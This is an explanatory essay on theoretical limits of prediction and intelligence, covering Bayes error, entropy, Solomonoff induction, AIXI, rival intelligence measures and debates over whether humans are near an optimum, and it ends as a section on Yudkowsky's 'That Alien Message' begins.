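# Does intelligence have an upper bound? Limits on prediction and what they imply for AI

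## What an upper bound on intelligence or prediction would mean

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and can carry out any calculation on those data. For this intellect, "nothing would be uncertain" (1902 English translation). Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Laplace thought that astronomy gave people a faint idea of such an intellect. Clairaut, for example, had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet, and so predicted roughly when in 1759 it would return. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows laws just as strict as the comet's, and that only ignorance keeps people from predicting its path.

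It matters for artificial intelligence how close any real reasoner could come to such foresight, because many researchers expect an eventual superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that people often assume such a system's power would be practically unbounded, and they trace part of the assumption to Laplace. If the world is as predictable as he thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit that predictability and excel at anything.

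### Three questions that often run together

People who ask whether intelligence has a limit may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether intelligence itself has a maximum, whether the accuracy of predictions has one, or whether humans are already close to either.

Whether intelligence has a maximum depends on how it is measured. One formal measure has a maximum by construction, reached by AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. Whether accuracy has a maximum depends on the task and on what the predictor can observe. Even if intelligence had no maximum, every agent betting on a fair coin would win half the time on average.

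How close humans are to a limit is an empirical question, and the answer varies by task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, because anyone with more computing power can speed a program up, enlarge its memory and run many exact copies of it. This is a decent argument about thinking, but it doesn't establish much about forecasting, where more thinking helps only if there is more to infer from the available observations. The paper also states that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

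### A rain forecast and its floor

Suppose a forecaster must predict each morning whether it will rain, and everything she can observe gives rain a 70% chance every day. If she has to answer yes or no, she should always answer yes, and she will be right on 70% of days. No rule that uses the same information does better in the long run. Statisticians call the remaining 30% the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any predictor can reach with a given set of inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines the predictor that reaches it as the one that chooses, for each input, the answer with the lowest expected loss under the true probabilities of the outcomes.

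Yes-or-no accuracy is a crude measure because it gives the same marks to a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 51% and one who puts it at 99%. Two other scores grade the probability itself, and lower is better on both. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.51 bits on a wet day and 1.74 bits on a dry one, which averages 0.88 bits if it rains on 70% of such days. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. It comes from the United States Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950) noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to grade forecasts. The same 70% forecast has a Brier score of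 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one, which averages 0.21.

Both are *proper* scores, meaning that a forecaster minimises her expected loss by reporting the probability she really holds. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, gives a theorem that singles out log loss: apart from changes of scale, it is the only proper score that depends on nothing except the probability given to the actual outcome. He also connects it to *entropy*, the average uncertainty of an outcome. For the weather $W$,

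$$H(W) = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w),$$

which here comes to 0.88 bits. That it matches the log loss above is no accident. Entropy is the lowest expected log loss open to a predictor who knows the true probabilities and nothing else. Anyone who forecasts different probabilities pays the entropy plus a penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), which is zero only when the forecast is exactly right and otherwise positive. An overconfident forecaster who gives rain 90% every day pays 0.22 bits extra.

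Now suppose the forecaster has a barometer that reads low on three days out of four, and that rain follows 90% of low readings and 10% of high ones. It still rains on 70% of days overall, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, but using the barometer lowers the forecaster's minimum uncertainty and error. Her *conditional entropy*, the average uncertainty that remains once she uses the reading $B$, is $H(W \mid B) = 0.47$ bits, and her Bayes error is 10%.

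| Forecast of rain | Accuracy | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every day | 70% | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 90% every day | 70% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 70% every day (best without barometer) | 70% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 90% on low readings, 10% on high (best with barometer) | 90% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The forecaster with the barometer needn't be any cleverer than the others. She has an instrument.

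*Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance, and it can be calculated from the same table. Suppose the best human forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain every day. Compared with an ideal predictor that has no barometer, her headroom is zero in accuracy and 0.03 bits in log loss. If the ideal predictor may consult a barometer, her headroom is 20 percentage points in accuracy and 0.44 bits in log loss. So a claim that a task has little headroom is incomplete unless it specifies the score and the permitted observations.

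### Computation adds no information about the world

One might hope that a cleverer analysis of the old data could do the barometer's work. A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* rules this out. Let $D$ be all the forecaster's data and $g(D)$ the result of any computation on them, however elaborate. Then

$$I(W; g(D)) \le I(W; D),$$

where the mutual information $I(W;D) = H(W) - H(W \mid D)$ is the number of bits by which the data reduce uncertainty about the weather. In words, no computation on data adds information about the world. The reasoning is short. Whoever holds $D$ can work out $g(D)$ for herself, so holding both is worth no more than holding $D$. Discarding $D$ and keeping only $g(D)$ can't reduce her uncertainty on average, since she could always have ignored $D$. The barometer supplies 0.41 bits a day about rain; good processing keeps all of them and bad processing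 loses some.

Laplace gave an example of this loss long before information theory existed. In it, twenty witnesses pass a story from one to the next, and each account has a 9/10 chance of being true to the one before. He calculated that the story's probability of being true falls below 1/8 by the end, and he compared the effect to looking at an object through several panes of glass.

The inequality is easy to over-read, though. It counts the information present in the data whether or not anyone could feasibly extract it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this misleads people about predictors with limited computation, and their clearest case is the pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits. The string's entropy is only $k$ bits, because the seed determines everything else.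 Yet they prove that for any predictor whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input, the uncertainty that remains is nearly the full $n$ bits. Take a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output as an illustration. An unlimited computer could try all the seeds against the opening stretch of the string, find the one that fits and call the rest perfectly, while every practical computer would be reduced to guessing. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe and nobody has proved.)

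Computation can turn information already in the data, sometimes a great deal of it, into a usable prediction, but it can't replace an observation that nobody made.

### "Irreducible" relative to what?

Machine-learning researchers often call the floor *irreducible* or *aleatoric* uncertainty, and contrast it with *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. In the rain example, the floor of 0.88 bits was irreducible only for a forecaster without a barometer.

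Laplace illustrated this with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone is about to draw a ball from urn C. A person who knows only this gives black a probability of 1/3, a person who also knows that urn A holds white balls gives it 1/2, and a person who knows that A and B both hold white balls is certain of black. The contents of urn C are the same in all three cases, which is why Laplace wrote that probability is "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge".

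Hüllermeier and Waegeman reach the same conclusion for learning machines. In their example, two classes of objects overlap when described by a single feature, so even the best classifier makes mistakes in the overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the error that had seemed irreducible. Their standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin toss, but they note an exception in brackets for Laplace's demon. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes that nobody can measure the state of every object in the universe, so every real predictor works from a coarse description, and raises the question of whether aleatoric uncertainty should be considered absolute.

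For most practical purposes, it shouldn't matter whether an outcome is inherently random or only seems random because information is missing, except possibly in fundamental physics. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes the throw of a die, which is random only for a model that leaves out the microscopic detail, from chance built into the underlying theory, where there is no hidden detail for a richer model to track. In this report, *irreducible uncertainty* therefore always means uncertainty that remains for any predictor given a stated body of information.

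### Four sources of error

Laplace's intellect lives in a world without chance, sees everything in it, knows all its laws and can do any calculation. Each assumption rules out a different source of prediction error.

**Chance in the world.** If some events have no sufficient cause, then even a complete description of the present leaves several futures open. Laplace denied that such events exist, but they do on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics. Heninger and Johnson do not take a position on whether the world is deterministic. The answer matters little to a forecaster, because a quantity that no instrument could ever measure limits her as much as a random one would.

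The forecaster without a barometer is limited by **missing observations**. More thought or more years of the same records don't help her, but a new kind of measurement does. How much it helps varies a lot. In a chaotic system, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, a better instrument may let her forecast only slightly further ahead.

**Too few examples to learn from.** The forecaster in the example knew that the chance of rain was 70%, but a real one has to estimate it from past days. If the days are independent and she uses the observed frequency over $N$ of them, her expected Brier score is 0.21 × (1 + 1/$N$), which is 0.231 after ten days and 0.212 after a hundred. More days bring the score closer to 0.21 but not below it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding features to make up for missing observations lowers this minimum but makes the rule harder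 to learn. A forecaster with one two-position instrument has two probabilities to estimate, but with twenty she has about a million, one for each combination of readings, and most combinations will occur too rarely for her to learn from.

Additional examples also have to be the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes uncertainty that no amount of data from the same source would remove, but that a single sample from a different source would. For example, someone who has only read her barometer at sea level can't learn from those readings how far it drops on a mountain, however many she takes. She could learn a lot about this from one trip up the mountain.

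**Too little computation** limits prediction when the data contain the answer but the predictor can't work it out in the time available, as with the pseudorandom string. This is the limit that faster machines and better algorithms directly push back.

Researchers disagree about whether error is irreducible when it comes from a badly chosen family of models, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that some researchers call it irreducible because no amount of data removes it while the family stays the same. Others call error irreducible only if no possible model could remove it, because the inputs lack the needed features. The stricter definition is the right one for asking about the best possible predictor, which is free to change the model.

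### Two ways to have little headroom

Heninger and Johnson point out that a task can leave almost no room above human performance for opposite reasons. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful adult never loses, so a superintelligence can at best draw against her. Or the task may be impossible for anyone to do well, like predicting the toss of a fair coin.

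Humans and machines would tie in both cases, but we can distinguish the cases by their absolute scores, which are near perfect for noughts and crosses and at chance for calling the coin. A high-speed camera pointed at the coin might raise the limit on how well it can be called. No instrument would help a noughts-and-crosses player, because she already has all the information she needs.

A long record of failed predictions is weak evidence that the limit on prediction is low. Laplace recalls that the comet of 1456 terrified Europe, where people took comets for signs of divine anger. Four orbits later, astronomers were waiting for the same comet on a date they had calculated. Medieval forecasters of comets did badly because they lacked the laws of motion and a catalogue of earlier sightings, and far better prediction turned out to be possible.

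Showing that a ceiling is low requires an argument about what limits every predictor, including those nobody has built. Genewein and colleagues list possible limits on a superintelligence, including the speed of light, the finite precision of measurements, the time real experiments take and the difficulty of some computations. They admit that the list doesn't easily settle whether any particular feat, such as simulating a full human brain, is possible.

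## The best possible agent in theory, and measures of intelligence with no maximum

The rain forecaster in the earlier example knew the true probabilities, but a real predictor has to learn the laws behind its observations as it goes. A theory of the best possible predictor therefore has to cover learning too. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every computable law at once, and Marcus Hutter later extended it from prediction to action. Hutter's agent, AIXI, is the strongest candidate for a greatest possible intelligence. It is the most intelligent agent under one definition of intelligence, but under a rival definition there is no maximum.

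### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a predictor sees a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and must estimate how likely the next symbol is to be a 1. *Solomonoff induction* treats every computer program that prints such a string as a hypothesis about where the string comes from. A program of length $\ell$ bits starts with the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. When a new symbol arrives, the predictor discards the programs that would have printed something else. The probability of a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight belonging to programs that print a 1 next.

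The weights are a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone says 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. If the program for this formula is 20 bits longer than the program for counting in twos, it starts with about a millionth of the weight. Because that weight isn't zero, the predictor would switch from the simple rule to the formula if the next number were 58.

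The hypotheses can be probability laws instead of fixed strings, which allows for chance. A law $\mu$ then has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records of that length.

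It's easy to show how well this predictor does. Let $M$ be the probability it assigns to a whole string, which is the weighted sum over all the laws. Since the true law $\mu$ is one of them,

$$M(x_1 \dots x_n) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\, \mu(x_1 \dots x_n).$$

The probability of a whole string is the product of the forecasts along the way, so taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives a statement about log loss:

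$$-\log_2 M(x_1 \dots x_n) \le -\log_2 \mu(x_1 \dots x_n) + K(\mu).$$

The left side is the total log loss of Solomonoff induction after $n$ symbols. The first term on the right is the total for a forecaster who knew the true law from the start. So having to learn the law adds at most $K(\mu)$ bits to the total loss, however long the predictor runs. If the law behind the daily rain took 100 bits to write down, then after 10,000 days Solomonoff induction would have averaged at most 0.01 bits a day more than the minimum of 0.88. No learner could average less than 0.88 in the long run.

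When the true law is deterministic, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. The informed forecaster's loss is then zero, so Solomonoff induction loses at most $K(\mu)$ bits in total, and it loses at least one bit on each wrong guess. It therefore makes no more mistakes than there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015) cite this bound in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so there may be no way to tell that the predictor has made its last one.

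Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because calculating the surviving weight requires knowing which programs will eventually print the observed string. A program that has printed nothing so far may start printing later, or it may run forever without printing anything. No general procedure can determine which will happen. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s to be unsolvable.

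### From prediction to action

Unlike a predictor, which only watches, an agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees next. In the framework Legg and Hutter use, the agent sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's only goal is to collect reward. This goal can cover many tasks, because the environment can give reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else a tester specifies. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins, she should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, she should switch to none or two, and a good agent would notice this after some rounds.

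AIXI puts Solomonoff induction inside such an agent. Its hypotheses are programs that describe whole environments, including how they respond to actions and what they reward. Simple environments again start with more weight than complex ones. After every exchange, AIXI revises the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted what happened. It then calculates the expected total reward of each available action across all possible futures, assuming it will also choose as well as possible later. It takes the action with the highest expected total, so it can give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

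AIXI also explores without any special instruction. Genewein and colleagues explain that an action that reveals useful information raises the reward AIXI can expect later, so the planning step already takes that benefit into account. AIXI stops seeking information when more of it would no longer raise the expected reward.

AIXI is optimal on average across environments, but there are always some in which a worse reasoner does better by luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it, so after a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

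### A score that AIXI maximises by construction

The *Legg-Hutter score* turns this average into a measure of intelligence. For an agent $\pi$ it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The formula follows Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Breadth matters a great deal. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a lower score than a crude agent that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can't do anything else.

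AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. The score is the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this expectation. Legg and Hutter say openly that they derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Anyone who rejects this definition of the score therefore has no reason to accept the maximum.

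No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can run Solomonoff induction. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score is also hard to turn into a practical test, because one can only compute it in the limit.

Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can still, in principle, come as close to the maximum as one likes. Their version of the score discounts later rewards, so an agent could follow a table of AIXI's choices for the first $k$ steps, do anything afterwards, and lose very little. But if the environment can return ten different signals at each step, a table covering 100 steps needs about $10^{100}$ entries, and filling it in would require already knowing what AIXI does.

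The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for favouring simple ones. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objects that the weights contradict ordinary judgement. We usually give people more credit for solving harder problems, but in the Legg-Hutter score, all the environments above some level of complexity together count for less than a single simple one.

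### Every computable predictor has a sequence it always gets wrong

Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and no computable predictor is nearly as general. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows this with a diagonal argument. For any computable predictor $p$, we can construct an infinite sequence on which $p$ is always wrong. The first symbol is the opposite of what $p$ predicts when given the empty string, and each later symbol is the opposite of what $p$ predicts from the symbols before it. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running $p$ and flipping each prediction.

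If $p$ gives probabilities, the recipe writes down whichever symbol $p$ assigns the lower probability to, and $p$ still does no better than random guessing. The argument gives a second proof that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, because Solomonoff induction eventually learns every computable sequence and no computable predictor does.

The sequence that defeats $p$ is at most slightly more complex than $p$ itself, and Legg derives his main result from this. Suppose $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each one. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity above $n$, so $p$ itself must have a complexity of at least about $n$, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Predictors that can learn all these sequences do exist, and they need only slightly more than $n$ bits.

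Legg proves that in any consistent formal system, once $n$ is large enough, no one can prove that a particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$. He considers a short program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor learns all these sequences, and then prints that predictor. The search program only has to contain the number $n$ and some fixed code, so its length grows with the logarithm of $n$. If the search succeeded, the program would be a very short description of the predictor. But a predictor that general can't have such a short description when $n$ is large, so the search never succeeds. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, about as much information as 125 characters of plain text. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly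 experimental.

This result matters less for predicting the actual world than it first appears. Legg also constructs a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. A sequence that requires a complex predictor must keep exceeding that limit, and no feasible process generates such sequences, since $2^{300}$ is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

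However, the short predictor is extremely slow, because at each step it runs every program up to a certain length for an exponentially growing time. If predictors have to be fast, the diagonal argument applies again. Flipping a symbol takes almost no computation, so the sequence that a fast predictor always gets wrong takes barely longer to compute than the predictor's own forecasts. A machine can therefore always be unpredictable to one with slightly less computing power, provided that it has the weaker machine's program.

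### A scale with no top level

Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, turns this race into a measure of intelligence. In each round, a predictor program guesses which of two symbols an evader program will produce, and the evader wins if the guess is wrong. If the predictor has enough extra time compared with the evader, it can simulate all the short programs the evader might be, discard those that don't fit the moves so far, and from some round onwards always guess correctly. An evader with enough extra time can use the same method to always avoid being predicted.

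Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by how many steps they may use to compute their $n$th symbol, with a higher limit at each level. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it eventually learns to predict every evader. Requiring only eventual success gives the agent time to learn. Hibbard also criticizes the Legg-Hutter score for not allowing this time, since it counts rewards from the first step.

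He proves that any predictor whose running time stays below a *primitive recursive* function (a very large class that covers practically every running time anyone would meet) has a finite level, and that for every level there is such a predictor that reaches it, so there is no top score. He proves the same for machines with finite memory, which he considers more realistic because current physics implies that the universe holds a finite amount of information. In this version, the levels correspond to the number of internal states an evader may have, and an agent that reaches a given level sooner ranks higher.

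The climb gets expensive quickly. Hibbard's proof for the finite machines uses a predictor that simulates every possible evader of the permitted size. With 10 internal states there are $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, different rule tables for an evader to follow. (Many of them behave identically, and a cleverer predictor could save some of the work.)

The numbering of the levels is also partly a matter of convention. Hibbard proposed ranking predictors by how fast the running times of their defeated opponents grow, and chose one particular way to measure that growth. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates these two ideas and calls the choice of measure somewhat arbitrary. Other ways of measuring growth give other scales.

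Legg and Hutter's scale has a maximum and Hibbard's doesn't, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because on both scales every computable agent has a better computable agent above it. Computable agents can get close to the Legg-Hutter maximum, but none attains it. The scales differ in how much an improvement adds to the score. Once an agent does well in simple environments, it can gain very little on the Legg-Hutter scale, while on Hibbard's the step from level 1,000 to level 1,001 counts for as much as the step from 1 to 2. Replacing each level $m$ by $m/(m+1)$ would keep Hibbard's scores below 1 without changing the rank of any agent.

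Whether intelligence has an upper bound therefore depends on the measure, since the same agents can be placed on a bounded or an unbounded scale. A test can also have an unintended ceiling. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a modified Legg-Hutter measure with a finite number of environments, and Hibbard points out that it can't tell agents apart above some level.

### The choice of universal machine

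The length of a program depends on its language, which the theory represents as the *universal machine* that runs it. This matters little for Solomonoff induction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes each complexity by at most that length. For example, a ten-bit translation program raises the bound on mistakes by ten.

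AIXI has no such guarantee. Hibbard argued in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that the Legg-Hutter score is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter show how a bad choice can trap AIXI in any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. They construct an environment that acts normally as long as the agent behaves that way, but pays zero reward forever after the first deviation, which they call hell. They then choose a universal machine on which the program for this environment is very short, so that it starts with about half of all the weight. An AIXI agent built on that machine will do nothing for as long as it expects at least some small amount of reward from doing nothing. It can't discover that deviating wouldn't be punished, because doing nothing produces exactly the observations that a normal world would produce.

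If the small amount is 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1, this machine needs only a ten-bit translation program to imitate the ordinary one. Those ten bits add at most ten mistakes to Solomonoff induction's total, but with this machine the AIXI agent may never explore. In Leike and Hutter's example of a prediction game, the agent gets only one bit in three right and loses to a player who guesses at random. A predictor sees the right answer even after a wrong guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can hold a false belief about the other actions indefinitely.

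The same construction undermines the score by showing how much it depends on the choice of universal machine. Whichever machine defines the score, some version of AIXI built on another machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible relative to some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

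Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. If we require the machine to translate easily to and from a reference machine, we still have to choose the reference machine. Another proposal was to measure how easily all universal machines simulate one another and look for a stable average, but no stable average exists. Forcing the agent to explore more does remove the dependence on the machine in one sense, since there is an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. But that agent has to try actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely damaging or dangerous.

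Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice and suggest that the remedy may be to gather as much data as possible from the sources one cares about. That seems right for prediction, where more data reduces the effect of any starting bias. The remedy helps an agent less if its starting assumptions keep it from collecting the data. The AIXI bound is therefore best understood as relative to an assumption about which worlds are likely, just as the minimum error in the rain example was relative to the available instruments.

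### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI also considers only computable environments. AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses includes AIXI or another agent like it. Real agents, by contrast, are physical objects within their environments, and other agents make predictions about them.

A machine that is part of the world it predicts faces a limit that more data or faster computers can't remove. Suppose a machine must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Both answers are wrong, because "yes" predicts that the answer will be no, and "no" predicts that it won't be. An outside observer could easily predict the machine's answer, as long as the observer didn't interfere. The physicist David Wolpert has generalised arguments of this kind in a theory of "inference devices", and concludes that no device can correctly predict everything about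 a universe that contains it, whatever the laws of that universe. In this limited sense, Laplace was wrong even about a deterministic universe, unless his intellect is outside it.

Two agents trying to predict each other also cannot always both succeed. Hibbard notes that his contest between predictor and evader is mathematically the same as matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player could foresee the other's choice perfectly, both would win every round, which is impossible.

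In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published an extension of the theory. According to Genewein and colleagues, it lets AIXI-like agents reason about environments that contain them and other agents of the same kind. This fixes a defect in AIXI, but it can't make the yes-or-no question answerable or let both players win at matching pennies, because those are logically impossible.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that an agent cannot in general work out how far ahead its own predictions of chaotic systems will hold. The paper only sketches a proof, based on the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the claim rules out only a single method that works for every system. Even if the claim is right, a forecaster can still use a formula in the paper to estimate how far ahead predictions will hold for an individual system whose rate of error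 growth is known.

All these self-prediction limits apply to questions whose answers depend on the predictor's own output. They therefore matter more in finance and strategy, where a forecast can change a share price and an opponent can respond to a plan, than in astronomy, where predicting an eclipse doesn't alter it.

### AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg-Hutter score to place all possible minds on one continuum. The paper defines human-level AI as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is much further along the continuum, and the paper requires such a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the endpoint, which increasingly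 powerful systems can approach but never reach.

Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They use it to bound superintelligence from above, which complements the usual method of extrapolating from current systems. They argue that it can also guide practice, roughly because developers train language models to minimise log loss over a huge and varied body of text, which in the ideal case approximates Solomonoff induction. Adding planning then gives something that resembles AIXI. They take this as some support for the view that current methods could go quite far, but call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also report that, for the known brute-force approximations to AIXI, the computation needed for each equal gain in intelligence grows very rapidly.

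The endpoint rests on two assumptions that the paper mentions. The first is that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, which most researchers accept but Roger Penrose disputes. The second is that average performance over all computable worlds is a good guide to performance in ours, which the paper acknowledges is open to criticism.

But even if we accept both, we can't work out how far along the continuum humans are just from knowing where it ends, and nobody can compute a person's score. Any claim that the gap between people and AIXI is large or small needs separate evidence.

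### Whether humans are already close to the optimum

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, believes there is little room for improvement. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet objects to talk of future AI with an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," Chollet writes. The ratio is how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations, and its theoretical optimum, according to Towell, is Solomonoff induction. Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because once the ball is nearly spherical, further polishing achieves little. He regards speed, working memory and perfect recall as separate advantages, which people can mostly get from external tools.

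Towell supports Chollet by saying that people score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles in which one must infer a rule from a few examples, while AI systems score far lower despite much more training. The claim about AI systems no longer holds for the first version of the test, on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in December 2024. A high score after an enormous amount of training doesn't prove efficient learning, so this result doesn't refute Chollet, but the scores no longer support him as they did.

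Towell accepts that people learn efficiently but disputes what follows from this. He first objects that no learning method is best for all problems, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies, so human learning can be near-optimal only for the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. This objection does not rule out an optimum, because the theorem gives all problems equal weight and Solomonoff induction deliberately does not. Leike and Hutter's results about the choice of machine would have given Towell a stronger argument.

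His point about working memory is stronger. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can still only think about how a few of them interact at a time, and some patterns only show up when all of them are considered together. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose thousands of parts affect one another at once. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold has more capacity than people, not a better conversion ratio. That may be right, but then the bound on the ratio doesn't limit what machines can do. A system that learned as efficiently as a person but could hold a hundred times as much in working memory would solve problems that no person could, whether or not we called it more intelligent.

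It also isn't clear that the human ratio is close to the optimum. Checking would require giving the ideal learner the same experience as the person. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that a trained AI model has to be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. For people, that experience would include whatever evolution has built into the brain, and nobody knows how to encode that in bits. Chollet may be right, but his claim is a conjecture without such a comparison.

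*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, answers a related criticism. It accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that it has limits, but argues that nothing makes those limits fall near the human level. Chimpanzees and humans don't differ along one simple dimension either, yet humans went to the Moon. The comparison shows that one large gap between minds was possible, but not whether another lies above us, which is the point in dispute.

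The physicist David Deutsch gives a different reason for thinking that no mind could be of a higher kind than ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. On his view, other minds could surpass us only in speed and memory, both of which we can increase with machines. He models this idea on the universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and storage.

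Legg's diagonal argument looks like a counterexample to Deutsch's claim. If a person's reasoning is computable, she would mispredict some computable sequence at every step. A defender of Deutsch could reply that she would understand the rule once someone showed it to her, and that explaining something is different from guessing it from data. That reply seems fair, but it makes the claim compatible with very large differences in performance, since "given enough time" could mean a million years.

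In his 2012 essay *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter imagined a society of minds running inside a computer that keeps getting faster. As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, the inhabitants might notice no change in themselves but see the outside world slowing down. People outside would see the society do centuries of thinking in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait as long as they did to observe tomorrow's weather.

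## Inferring physics from three video frames of a falling apple

Solomonoff induction eventually learns any computable law, but that guarantee doesn't cover how much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little data. The best-known claim about this is in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the passage is wrong, or at least misleading. The two disagree less than it seems, because most of titotal's objections concern a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made.

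### A message in the stars

The story takes place in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People treat each change as one bit. The changes stop after a month and a half, when people have 4,194,304 bits, which they arrange in a grid.

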